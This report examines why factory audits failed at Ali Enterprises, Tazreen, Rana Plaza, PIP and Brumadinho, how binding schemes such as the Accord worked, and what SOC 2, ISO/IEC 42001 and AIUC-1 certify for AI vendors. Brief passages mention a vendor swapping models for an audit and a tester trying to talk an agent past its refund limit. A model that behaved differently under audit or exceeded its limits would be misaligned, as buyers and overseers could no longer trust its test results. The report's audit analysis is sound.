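After a factory fire or collapse, police, engineers and journalists examine a building that an auditor may have described only weeks earlier, and anyone can compare their findings with the auditor's. Three disasters at clothing factories in Pakistan and Bangladesh killed about 1,500 people between September 2012 and April 2013. Auditors had reported on factories in all three buildings.

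These cases can show how audits fail, but not how often. An auditor may never look for the fatal hazard, may look and miss it, or may report it and see nothing change. Investigators study these cases because people died, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how many factories with good reports are deadly. More than 3,000 factories held the same certificate as the one that burned in Karachi, and nobody knows how many of the others kept their fire exits locked, or how many had unlocked one because an auditor insisted.

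### Ali Enterprises, Karachi

Ali Enterprises sewed jeans, mostly for the German discount retailer KiK. In 2012 it obtained an SA8000 certificate from RINA, an Italian company founded to inspect ships. Social Accountability International owned the standard, and its accreditation affiliate had approved RINA. RINA passed the inspection to RI&CA, a Pakistani firm that the affiliate had not accredited. According to *Responsibility Outsourced*, a report for the American union federation AFL-CIO (Finnegan, 2013), nobody from RINA or Social Accountability International ever visited the factory.

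RI&CA inspected between 25 June and 5 July, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August, according to Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*, a reprint of Walsh and Greenhouse's New York Times investigation *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). The investigation also describes a subsidy of up to $4,100 for an SA8000 inspection, which the government paid in full only if the factory got its certificate. RI&CA's inspections had led to 118 certificates in about five years, while the larger firm Bureau Veritas had awarded 46 in Pakistan in twice that time. RI&CA may simply have had more customers, since these figures are counts and not pass rates. But the subsidy gave those customers another reason to want a pass.

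*Human rights fitness of the auditing and certification industry?* (2021), a study by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), gives the fullest account of the audit report. ECCHR is a legal organisation that has supported the survivors' cases against RINA and KiK, so it is not neutral, but much of what it lists is easy to check.

| What the audit report said | What investigators and witnesses described |
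|---|---|
| Exits and emergency exits were unlocked and clear | All the fire doors but one were locked, and fabric lay in the aisles |
| There were enough fire extinguishers | There was one, which had failed in an earlier fire |
| Enough workers had fire training | The company named on the training certificates did not exist |
| 400 people worked there | About 1,000 usually did |
| The local labour department inspected every year | Unions and the press said the province prohibited state inspections |

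The building also had bars on its windows, no working alarm and an illegal wooden mezzanine. On 11 September, three weeks after RINA issued the certificate, a fire broke out among rolls of denim in the storage area. The mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs, according to a federal report quoted in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. Reported death tolls range from 258 to nearly 300.

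It is still unclear whether the inspectors went inside the factory. An early newspaper report, reprinted in Pakistan Today as *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, said two inspectors had visited. ECCHR doubts this in its study, because the audit report was inconsistent about the number of buildings and left out the mezzanine. Either the inspectors visited and missed hazards that the standard required them to look for, or they did not visit and somebody invented the findings.

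An ordinary inspector could have found the locked exit. Abdulrauf Shaikh inspected the factory for another clothing company in 2010, in 2011 and in July 2012, and found a locked fire exit each time. He told the New York Times that when he confronted the owners, they replied that they were SA8000-certified and didn't care whether he passed them. They may have been bluffing, since all his visits came before the August certificate, although the Clean Clothes Campaign describes that certificate as an extension of an earlier one. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run a model business.

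RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit and that conditions changed in the roughly two months before the fire. Such changes could explain some of the differences, such as locked doors, but not the missing external staircase that Pakistani law required. RINA's account also fits badly with Shaikh's visits, the last of which took place in the month RI&CA finished its inspection.

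The cause of the fire is also disputed. The owners' supporters blamed sabotage from the start, and police investigators said in 2012 that they had ruled it out. But in September 2020 an antiterrorism court in Karachi sentenced two former members of a political party, the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, to death for arson, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Four gatekeepers received life terms and the owners received no sentence. Even if the fire was arson, open exits, clear passages and a working alarm would have saved many of the workers, if not all, according to a simulation by the research group Forensic Architecture.

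After the fire, Social Accountability International announced that RINA would stop issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan, and its board banned subcontracted inspections there. RINA suspended its relationship with RI&CA but resisted calls to withdraw the other certificates. Social Accountability International also ordered fire inspections at every certified factory in Pakistan. Buyers can learn more about error rates from such inspections than from any inquiry into one fire, because the inspections include factories that did not burn.

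### Tazreen Fashions, near Dhaka

In November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh killed at least 112 workers. In a 2011 audit, an assessor working for Walmart had rated the factory "orange", the retailer's label for high-risk conditions. Walmart stopped ordering from a factory for a year only if it received three such ratings in two years, so production could continue after one. The factory received a milder rating after a second visit that summer.

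The building had several storeys and no outside fire escape. Its staircases led down to the ground floor, where the company stored yarn and fabric and where the fire started. Survivors said managers told them to go back to work after the alarm rang.

Walmart said afterwards that it had already stopped authorising production at Tazreen and that a supplier had sent work there without permission. If so, Walmart had received the warning but had not stopped its supplier from using the factory. The auditor is the least culpable in this case. Gap's records, described earlier, showed the same weakness on a larger scale, as a failing grade changed little until the factory stood to lose its orders.

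The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Social Auditing in the Garment Industry* (2019) also lists Tazreen among the notable failures of amfori's BSCI programme. The programme was in use at the site of the next disaster too.

### Rana Plaza, near Dhaka

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building with five clothing factories. Two of them had gone through BSCI audits. The Indian subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, audited one of the five, Phantom Apparel, using BSCI's tools. Bureau Veritas audited another.

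TÜV Rheinland reported that the building was of "good construction quality", according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. But the owner had added storeys without proper permission, and the upper floors carried heavy generators and sewing machines. Cracks appeared on 23 April 2013. The shops and a bank on the lower floors stayed shut the next morning, but factory managers ordered their workers in, and the building collapsed.

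Although no auditor could have seen those cracks months earlier, anyone could have counted the floors and asked for the permit that covered them. The audit was not designed to check structural safety, and the auditor's favourable remark about construction made this hard for a reader to notice. Complainants also alleged that TÜV Rheinland had missed child labour and restrictions on unions at Phantom Apparel, both of which were within the audit's scope.

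### Breast implants and a mining dam

Two cases outside the clothing trade suggest that requiring certification by law does not by itself prevent false passes. These cases matter because clothing audits are mostly voluntary and cheap, so their failures might be weak evidence about legally required certification.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade kind from 2001 until French authorities exposed it in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, which PIP chose and paid, had certified that the implants met European rules. It was a "notified body", a private firm authorised to check products under European law. The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies. *Human rights fitness of the auditing and certification industry?* describes how PIP switched to the approved silicone for each inspection, which TÜV Rheinland had announced weeks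 ahead. The rules allowed surprise visits but did not require them, and TÜV Rheinland never made one. It also never read the company's business records or ordered a test of the product, although it recorded 38 deviations or anomalies between 1997 and 2006.

At Brumadinho in Brazil, a dam holding back mining waste broke in January 2019 and killed 272 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of another German company, TÜV SÜD, had signed a declaration that the dam was stable. Evidence from public investigations suggests that its engineers knew the measured safety factor was too low and changed the required minimum. Vale, the mining company paying for the declaration, had reportedly hinted that it could hire a competitor. TÜV SÜD was also negotiating a more valuable consulting contract on the same dam, which depended on a positive result.

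The mining authority could not have caught this from what it received, because operators had to send it the declaration but not the audit report with the measurements. It had six people in the state to oversee the safety of 345 waste dams. A buyer who gets an AI vendor's certificate without the test results cannot check it either.

Each of these failures calls for a different remedy.

| Disaster | What happened to the fatal hazard | What might have caught it or forced action |
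|---|---|---|
| Ali Enterprises | Reported as absent, after a poor inspection or none | An independent repeat visit |
| Tazreen | High risk reported, orders continued | A duty on the buyer to stop orders or pay for repairs |
| Rana Plaza | Outside the audit's stated scope | A structural engineer with access to plans and permits |
| PIP implants | Hidden on inspection days | Surprise visits and laboratory tests of finished implants |
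| Brumadinho | Apparently known, then declared acceptable | Measurements sent to an authority able to review them |

After the implant scandal, the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least every three years, each including a test of a recently made product. Unannounced tests could also catch an AI vendor that switches models for an audit, if the auditor uses an ordinary customer account and doesn't tell the vendor which one.

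### The scope defence

TÜV Rheinland said that nobody had asked it to inspect the structure of Rana Plaza. According to Human Rights Watch, the company also said that it had used BSCI's audit tools and procedures, but that the BSCI system did not cover fire and building safety.

There is a good case for this defence. A labour auditor who spends a day or two in one tenant's workshop can't judge the strength of the columns beneath it. A structural assessment requires an engineer with drawings, load calculations and perhaps concrete samples, and it costs far more than a social audit. If courts held auditors liable for every hazard in a building, they would have to charge for inspections that no client had ordered or stop working in dangerous places. An honest, narrow audit is also more useful than a broad one that the auditors lack the skill to carry out.

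The defence works only if the people relying on the audit know its limits. A report that praises a building's construction gives them reason to think somebody checked the building. Workers at Rana Plaza could not read the report, since BSCI did not publish its audits. The defence also does not answer the complaints about child labour and unions.

RINA argued that its audit described the factory in early summer and did not cover its condition in September. Social Accountability International and its accreditation affiliate said that RINA was "solely responsible for decisions at that facility". RINA also criticised the government for failing to follow up inspections, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Each argument may be defensible alone, but together they meant that no organisation in the certification chain accepted responsibility for the more than 250 deaths.

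Social Accountability International's founder, Alice Tepper Marlin, defended the system by arguing that it set a baseline in countries with corruptible governments and weak unions, and that scrapping it could drive orders and jobs out of Pakistan and Bangladesh. Her argument reasonably supports keeping some form of inspection, but it gives little support for letting a factory owner present the result as proof of safety.

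A later accident shows that even more thorough inspectors can miss a hazard outside the scope of their inspection. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in Bangladesh, killing 13 people. *Failing workers by design* (Miedema, 2019) compares a TÜV Rheinland audit of the factory from May 2016 with inspections by engineers from the Bangladesh Accord, a binding safety agreement between brands and unions. TÜV Rheinland's auditor found nine safety problems and gave the factory a B, which required no follow-up. The Accord's engineers had found 131 in 2014. The factory had made repairs since then, so a fairer comparison is with the more than 40 of those problems that were still uncorrected in August 2016. But the Accord's programme did not cover boilers, and it began a pilot programme for them only after the accident.

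AI buyers can look for such gaps before they sign a contract. A bank licensing a hiring program could list the failures that would hurt it most, such as the program rejecting qualified women, and ask the vendor who checks for each. If the vendor can't name anyone who checks for a particular failure, the bank would need to test for it itself.

### Attempts to make auditors pay

The people harmed by a false pass usually have no contract with the auditor, so they need another legal route. In 2015 lawyers for survivors of the Karachi fire asked RINA for mediation on behalf of 180 families, but RINA rejected any compensation, according to ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*. Prosecutors in Turin had opened a criminal investigation after receiving a report from the same lawyers in 2014, and commissioned their own fire experts. The case moved to Genoa, where RINA has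 its headquarters, in early 2016, but had brought the families no result by that November, when ECCHR published its account.

In 2018 the survivors' association and several unions and campaign groups filed a complaint under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Member governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, run contact points that hear such complaints and can mediate, but can't order anyone to pay. Two mediation meetings in Italy produced draft terms that the complainants were willing to sign, but RINA was not. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, the agreement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits.

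The contact point then recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting liability. The Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020) records that the contact point could not publish the mediator's report because RINA objected. By August 2022, according to OECD Watch, RINA had given money to a school in Lahore but nothing to the families, and had declined to apologise because it did not consider itself a cause of the fire. RINA did report new procedures for managing risk. KiK had paid $1 million in emergency relief soon after the fire.

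The complaint over Rana Plaza ended in much the same way. Survivors and campaign groups filed it in Germany in 2016, after a complaint to BSCI had failed. Two of the people behind it, Carolijn Terwindt of ECCHR and Gisela Burckhardt of the women's rights group FEMNET, describe the process in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. The complainants could not campaign publicly for two years, which took away their main source of pressure. TÜV Rheinland left the talks while the parties were drafting the final agreement. The German contact point recommended a wider discussion of whether audit reports should be public and whether factory owners should pay for audits.

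In Canada, other Rana Plaza survivors and relatives sued Bureau Veritas and the retailer Loblaw, which had bought clothes from a factory in the building. An Ontario court dismissed the claim in 2017, the province's appeal court agreed in 2018, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2019. The Ontario courts applied the law of Bangladesh, under which most of the claims were too late. They also held that neither company had owed the workers a duty of care, and accepted Bureau Veritas's defence that its contract was for a social audit and did not include inspecting the structure.

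The implant patients did better, because TÜV Rheinland had certified the implants under a product safety law. PIP was insolvent, so the patients sued TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice held that the law on medical devices protected patients but left liability to national courts, so their prospects depended on where they sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that certifiers owed patients a duty of care, without deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had breached it. A French appeals court found that it had.

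Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in 2020 over the Brumadinho dam collapse, but the case had produced no verdict five years later. Such delays are common. RINA has faced a separate civil suit in Genoa over a ferry it had certified, which sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Court-appointed experts found negligence in RINA's checks and filed a 687-page report, according to *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (2026). By then 18 years had passed since the sinking, and the judge had yet to rule.

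These outcomes help to explain why auditors have so little to fear from a false pass. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, whom ECCHR's study cites, points to a further imbalance in German law. A financial auditor can be liable to the client for a report that is wrongly negative, but not to injured outsiders for one that is wrongly positive. If q is the chance that the client wins such a claim and M the damages, the earlier condition for reporting a problem, that the expected loss from exposure (p × L) exceeds future fees (R), becomes

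p × L > R + q × M

The law therefore adds a cost to reporting a problem and leaves L to consist mostly of lost reputation.

Changing the contract may be quicker than changing the law. After the three factory disasters, KiK added a clause to its audit contracts that made auditing firms liable, according to Wodajo's *Social audit reform options* (2019). Only KiK can make a claim under that clause, and Wodajo notes that brands could use it as another way to escape responsibility. Terwindt and Burckhardt propose a clause that lets workers claim damages if an audit missed a safety risk that later injured them. An auditor that had missed something major would then have to prove that it had followed professional standards.

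An AI buyer could write similar terms into a contract, but a claim would be harder to prove. The families in Karachi could point to a locked door that the audit report had listed as open. A rejected job applicant would have to show that a hiring program was biased, that a competent auditor would have found the bias, and that the applicant would probably have got the job without it.

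## Factory schemes with binding repairs and worker complaints

KiK's liability clause changed the contract between a brand and its auditor. After the Rana Plaza collapse, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, persuaded brands to sign a contract with the unions instead. Under this contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (2013), factories were still inspected, but brands also had a duty to the unions to ensure that repairs were made. Programmes on American farms and in Cambodian clothing factories have also tried to attach consequences to inspections.

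### What the brands signed

The brands pay for the Accord's inspections, and a factory has to accept the inspections to keep those brands as customers. Brands also have to help factories finance the repairs, with upfront payments where necessary. If a brand breaks its promises, the unions can take it to arbitration and then to court in its home country. A UNI official quoted by Eastern Eye said that two retailers had already had to pay large sums.

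Walmart, Target and Macy's were reluctant to risk lawsuits at home. They and other North American retailers set up the Alliance, the group studied in Boudreau's trial. Its members held each other to account without using the courts. The retailers' reluctance suggests that brands took the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

Brands and unions have renewed the contract several times. Since 2021 it has been called the International Accord, and it now covers Pakistan as well. By 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatory brands, the most so far, which buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers. In Bangladesh, the RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections, training and complaints line in June 2020. (RMG stands for ready-made garments.)

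### One exit gate, from inspection to repair

If an engineer records a lockable gate across a staircase exit as a finding, the factory adds it to a corrective action plan with a deadline, and the inspection body has to approve the plan. A weak column takes longer to fix because the factory must first commission a detailed engineering assessment, and it can't start the repair until the council's engineers have accepted that assessment.

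When the owner reports that the gate is gone, the repair's status changes to "pending verification". It changes to "verified as corrected" only after the engineers have checked the repair, and they add any new hazard they find on a return visit to the list. If the factory misses even one deadline, the inspection body marks it "behind schedule", as Just Style reported in 2019. If the owner keeps refusing to make repairs, every signatory brand has to stop ordering from the factory.

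The contract also requires regular public progress reports, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016). Outsiders can therefore see how much work is unfinished, which they cannot do under SMETA or BSCI.

### Hazards found and repaired

The first inspections covered 1,106 factories and found about 80,000 safety problems, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. That is about 72 per factory. The commercial audits that Short and colleagues analysed recorded an average of 6.5 violations, across wages and hours as well as safety. The counts are not directly comparable, because an engineer may list every faulty door separately while an auditor answers one question about exits. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the engineers inspected safety much more thoroughly.

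By November 2017, factories had completed about 80 percent of the repairs, and 94.8 percent of factories had removed lockable exits, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. But only 120 of more than 1,600 factories had fixed every problem found in their first inspection.

According to the latest figures, in the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), engineers had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories by 30 June 2026 and verified repairs to 81 percent of them. Comparing this percentage with the 2017 figure understates progress, because follow-up visits have added 60,413 hazards to the list and the 2017 figure included repairs that factories had reported but nobody had checked. With such repairs included, the 2026 figure is 88 percent.

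Factories have not reported fixing the remaining 12 percent, nearly 19,000 hazards. Some of the slowest repairs are among the most important in a fire. Engineers had verified little more than half of the repairs to fire alarms and automatic fire suppression systems.

Work on boilers is further behind. They were outside the Accord's scope when one exploded at the Multifabs factory in July 2017. By then, Multifabs had finished all its fire and structural repairs except installing sprinklers, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*. By June 2026, engineers had inspected 3,128 of the 4,007 boilers now covered. Factories said they had dealt with 73 percent of the problems found, but engineers had verified only 13 percent.

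Much of that gap is probably reported repairs still waiting to be inspected, since regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. Still, a buyer who saw only the factories' figure would think the boilers were much safer than anyone had confirmed. The council was stricter with the 641 boilers that had critical defects. Engineers had verified repairs to 51 percent of these, and the rest were out of use, temporarily or permanently.

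### Deaths before and after

The Tazreen fire and the Rana Plaza collapse killed more than 1,200 workers within five months. Since then, no factory covered by the Accord has had a disaster on that scale. The Multifabs explosion killed 13, and a gas explosion on 20 September 2026 killed at least nine people at Pretty Composite Textiles, near Dhaka. According to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*, a spark from an electric supply line near the site's boundary may have caused the gas explosion.

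Disasters are too rare for these numbers to prove the great improvement they suggest. If covered factories would otherwise have had one catastrophe every ten years on average, the chance of 13 years without one would be e^(−1.3), or 27 percent. With one every five years, it would be 7 percent. The removal of lockable exits is better evidence, because engineers checked it at hundreds of factories and people have died behind locked exits in many fires.

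People are still dying at factories outside the scheme. In 2025, a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, Dhaka, killed at least 16 people, and the International Accord blamed locked exits. The council had never inspected the site because no signatory brand had listed it as a supplier. In December 2026, a worker died after a boiler explosion at a factory in Gazipur, according to *Woman worker burnt in Gazipur garment factory boiler explosion dies* (2026). It is unclear whether that factory was in the programme.

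*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, by Bossavie, Cho and Heath, uses six rounds of the Bangladeshi government's national labour survey from 2003 to 2016, which neither brands nor inspectors could have influenced. It compares garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries that had followed similar trends before the Rana Plaza collapse. Working conditions in the garment industry improved after the collapse, but women's wages rose only in the short run. The study measures the combined effect of everything that changed after the collapse, including the Alliance's work, so it doesn't show how much the Accord contributed.

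### Complaints between inspections

Workers at covered factories can complain confidentially or anonymously. By November 2017 the Accord had resolved 208 complaints, and by November 2025 workers had filed more than 4,000, about matters such as violence, forced overtime and denied maternity benefits. Some got their jobs back, and others received maternity pay or compensation for injuries. Workers also have the right to refuse unsafe work, such as entering a building with cracks like Rana Plaza's, and to keep their regular income while their factory is closed for safety reasons.

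Complaints may be increasing because workers trust the line more, rather than because factories are getting worse. Boudreau suspected a similar effect in the recorded injuries at the Alliance's factories. The total is still small, at roughly one complaint for every 600 of the 2.5 million or so workers the programme has covered in Bangladesh over its whole history. A factory with no complaints may have no problems, or its workers may never have heard of the line.

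### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program, which began in Florida's tomato fields, relies more heavily on workers' reports. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, signed legally binding agreements with large food companies. The coalition says these buyers favour farms that follow the programme's code of conduct and stop buying from any farm the programme suspends. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms and investigates complaints.

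The coalition teaches workers the code so that they can recognise violations. If a crew leader regularly starts the clock an hour after the workers arrive, a worker who knows the rule can report it the same day, which gives the investigator a date, a field and a name to start from. An auditor who visits later would have to find the violation in records that the crew leader helped to write.

This arrangement may also ease workers' fear that their employer will lose orders. That fear led workers to help hide violations at the factories Transparentem investigated. The Fair Food Program tracks whether farms cooperate in resolving complaints, so a farm can keep its customers by fixing the problem a worker reports. Speaking up is then less likely to put the worker's colleagues out of work.

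The council grades growers on each standard in the code, using records from every audit and complaint investigation, according to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *2017 Annual Report* (2018). It publishes the results, most recently for the 2023–24 season in the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025). But the monitoring body's own staff write these reports, and they have an obvious interest in showing that the monitoring works. The results would be more convincing if an outside team repeated some of the worker interviews.

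The programme is growing, with more than 30 additional farms in 13 new states planned for 2024 and 2025, but it still covers a small part of American farm labour. It may also suit fresh produce unusually well. A farm suspended at harvest time can't store its tomatoes until it finds another buyer, so the penalty takes effect within days.

### Cambodia's experiment with publishing names

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, set up Better Factories Cambodia in 2001. Cambodia's government required all garment-exporting factories to take part. Monitors arrived unannounced in teams of at least two and checked about 405 items. The same team rarely visited a factory twice.

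Until November 2006, the programme published each factory's name and its violations after the second visit. It then stopped naming factories but continued the inspections. Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, used records from 1,154 inspections to see what difference ending the naming made.

| Visit | Items in order while the programme published names | Items in order after it stopped |
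|---|---|---|
| First | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Second | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| Third | 86.2% | 89.2% |

Compliance rose by 2.3 percentage points between the first and second visits while results were published, but by only 0.1 points after publication ended. Factories that joined later started at a higher level and so had less room to improve, which probably explains part of the difference. Ang and colleagues also found more improvement under publication in regressions that accounted for differences between factories.

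The end of publication mattered most at factories whose main buyer had no public commitment to social responsibility, where compliance fell, though not to its starting level. These factories had little to fear from their customers, so publicity was probably one of the few pressures on them. Active unions were not associated with better compliance in these data, unlike in the *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct* study.

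The programme resumed publication in March 2014 with a narrower focus. It posted every factory's results on 21 critical issues, including unlocked exits and correct overtime pay, and named the factories with the worst overall scores. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) found that compliance on the critical issues rose by 2.6 to 4.5 percentage points relative to other items. The two agencies that run the programme published the study, but not all of its results were flattering.

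Average compliance across all items fell from about 94 percent in 2010 to 89 percent in 2017. Robertson notes that the results are consistent with factories shifting effort towards the 21 published issues. Such a shift is welcome if it leads a factory to unlock its exits, but it also means that whoever chooses the published issues partly decides which problems factories neglect.

The worst factories' compliance did not improve when the programme named them, and it fell by 3.6 points relative to other factories. The programme had picked them for their low scores, which may account for some of the fall. Low scorers that later closed tended to be small. Naming a factory on a website will not get a second staircase built if the owner can't afford one.

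### How much credit the designs deserve

All three schemes had unusual advantages. Brands signed the Accord after the Rana Plaza collapse, the Fair Food Program grew out of a farmworkers' movement, and Cambodia made participation a condition of exporting. Some of their success may therefore come from public attention, which ordinary suppliers do not usually get. Short and colleagues linked such attention to greater improvement.

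These schemes also inspect far fewer sites than commercial auditing firms do. The Accord's inspections concentrate on safety, so an engineer who approves a factory's fire door hasn't checked whether its workers receive the minimum wage. Covering wages as thoroughly as safety would cost a brand much more per factory.

Factory owners reasonably object to paying for repairs such as sprinklers, which they can't take with them if the brand moves its orders to another country. The Accord's requirement that brands help with financing partly addresses this, but only if brands honour it. Some evidence also suggests that factories can afford to comply. Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2013), in *Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards?*, found that Cambodian factories that improved their compliance were more likely to survive. They found no sign that the type of buyer or access to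 credit explained this, though good managers may be better at both complying and staying in business.

Factory owners in Bangladesh now sit on the RMG Sustainability Council's board with brands and unions. This may make them more willing to cooperate, but it also gives them influence over the body that inspects their factories. In November 2025 the International Accord announced that the complaints line would start to cover wages, contracts and severance pay. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the council's board had approved a slower start with selected factories.

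The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal, and the International Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had unrepaired hazards. Pakistan's version took effect again in January 2026 with more than 100 brands. Four others, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL. A brand that stays out can still buy from a factory whose repairs other brands helped pay for.

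### The features they share

| Feature | Accord | Fair Food Program | Better Factories Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site does not control the inspector's pay | Brands fund the inspections | A separate council employs the monitors | The programme employs the monitors |
| Results are public | Repair progress | Compliance results and complaint totals | Names and violations, except from 2006 to 2014 |
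| Someone must make repairs | Factories, with help from brands | Farms that want to stay in the programme | Repeat visits and advice, with less compulsion |
| Refusal has a cost | Signatory brands stop ordering | Participating buyers stop buying | Bad publicity and the reaction of buyers |
| People inside can report between visits | Complaints line and safety committees | Trained workers and a complaints process | Mostly unions, where they exist |

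Cambodia's scheme is the weakest of the three on repairs and on reports between visits, and it is also the only one where the worst sites got worse. This is only a hint that those features matter, since the schemes differ in many other ways. Nobody has tested the features separately, and they probably depend on each other, as the parts of the Gujarat reform did. A complaints line does little good if the owner can ignore the complaints, and publishing a repair deadline has little effect if no customer cares whether the factory meets it.

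### Who could report on an AI system

An AI buyer could copy most of these features in a contract. It could pay the tester, publish the results, set deadlines for fixes and stop using a product that misses them. Worker complaints are harder to copy, because software has no workers inside it to notice changes made since the test.

An AI vendor's employees are the closest equivalent to the garment workers who file complaints in factory schemes. They know which tests the company ran and didn't publish, and whether the auditor saw the same model that customers use. Like garment workers, they may lose their jobs for speaking up, so they need whistleblower protection and a way to report problems to the auditor or the buyer instead of their own manager.

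Users see how the product behaves when nobody is testing it. A recruiter at the bank might notice that a hiring program has started to rank experienced candidates below recent graduates. Such a complaint usually goes to the vendor's support desk, so the vendor controls it, just as a factory manager controls a complaint box kept in the manager's office. The bank could collect all such reports itself or require the vendor to pass them to the auditor.

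The people an AI system makes decisions about have the strongest reason to complain but the least information. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and may not know that software made it. For complaints to be useful, the employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the software and explain where to report problems, and an independent body would have to look for patterns across many reports. If half of 400 complaints came from people with foreign degrees, who make up 1 percent of applicants, the auditor would know what to test next. The complaints could not show how often the software fails, because most of the people it wrongly rejects would never find out.

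## Security and management certificates sold to AI vendors

A bank that asks an AI vendor for evidence about its hiring software is more likely to get a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than a record of complaints. The vendor's sales staff may present either document as proof that the product is safe, but both mainly concern the company behind it. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, adds tests of the product itself.

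### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC reports date from 2011, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* in the Journal of Accountancy, a magazine published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The reports follow AICPA standards, and only an accounting firm can give the opinion in them.

The audit always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor then describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor designs a test for each control, records the results and gives an overall opinion.

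One common control requires that people who leave the company lose access to its systems within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the vendor's procedure, as it stood on a given date, could achieve that. For a Type II report, the auditor picks some of the people who left during the period and checks when each lost access. If nobody left, the auditor has nothing to test and should record that.

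A vendor could hold a clean SOC 2 report while its hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men, because the auditor checks who can change the program but not whom it recommends. Processing integrity, one of the subjects a SOC 2 audit can cover, comes closest to the bank's concern because it covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the vendor can leave it out of the audit, and a program can apply a biased rule accurately. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover AI, which may narrow this gap.

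Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 compliant", although accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report was "never meant to be a security guarantee".

Some accounting firms have also begun to evaluate AI systems directly. Another Journal of Accountancy article reports that most of these firms present the results in a format borrowed from SOC reports. A buyer should check whether the accountant examined the model or only the company, since the two reports can look alike.

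### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. The vendor first writes a scope statement specifying which parts of the company and which AI activities the certificate will cover. It decides how much risk it will accept, assesses its AI systems against that limit, and considers how they could affect people. It then chooses its controls and explains in a statement of applicability why it adopted or left out each control on the standard's list. It also has to audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

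The certifying firm checks that the vendor does all this and carries out a shorter surveillance audit each year. The auditing firm Sensiba writes that ANAB, an American accreditation body, first approved a certifier for the standard in September 2024. Certificates from ANAB-approved firms are therefore still in their first three-year cycle, and their record is too short to judge.

A vendor can meet the standard and still sell a product that behaves badly. For example, it might note that its hiring program may treat people with foreign degrees unfairly, rate the risk as acceptable and appoint someone to monitor it. The certifier could object if the risk exceeded the vendor's limit, but the vendor sets that limit. The certificate is more useful to the bank after something has gone wrong, because a certified vendor should at least have a person responsible for the problem and a procedure for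 correcting it.

The bank should ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability, because the certificate alone doesn't show which controls the vendor left out. A vendor could leave the hiring program outside the scope and still truthfully advertise itself as certified.

### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, argues that static risk assessments don't work well for agents, because an agent's behaviour can change with its context, its tools and the responses it gets from other systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) updates the standard every quarter, and certified vendors have to repeat the technical tests just as often.

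The tests make it harder for a vendor to pass with good paperwork alone. For example, if a customer-service agent is allowed to refund up to $100, a tester can pose as a customer and try to talk it into refunding more.

Frequent retesting also helps when a vendor keeps changing its product. Suppose an update introduces a fault at a random point in the year, and each test has an even chance of catching it. Customers would use the faulty agent for an average of 18 months before the fault was caught with yearly tests, compared with four and a half months with quarterly tests. But if the testers ask the same questions every quarter, they may miss the same fault every time.

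Vendors can still claim more than the tests support. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The company says the certificate covers data protection, operational boundaries, attack resistance and error prevention. Good results in these areas support the narrower claim that the agents met the standard in the situations tested, at the time of the tests.

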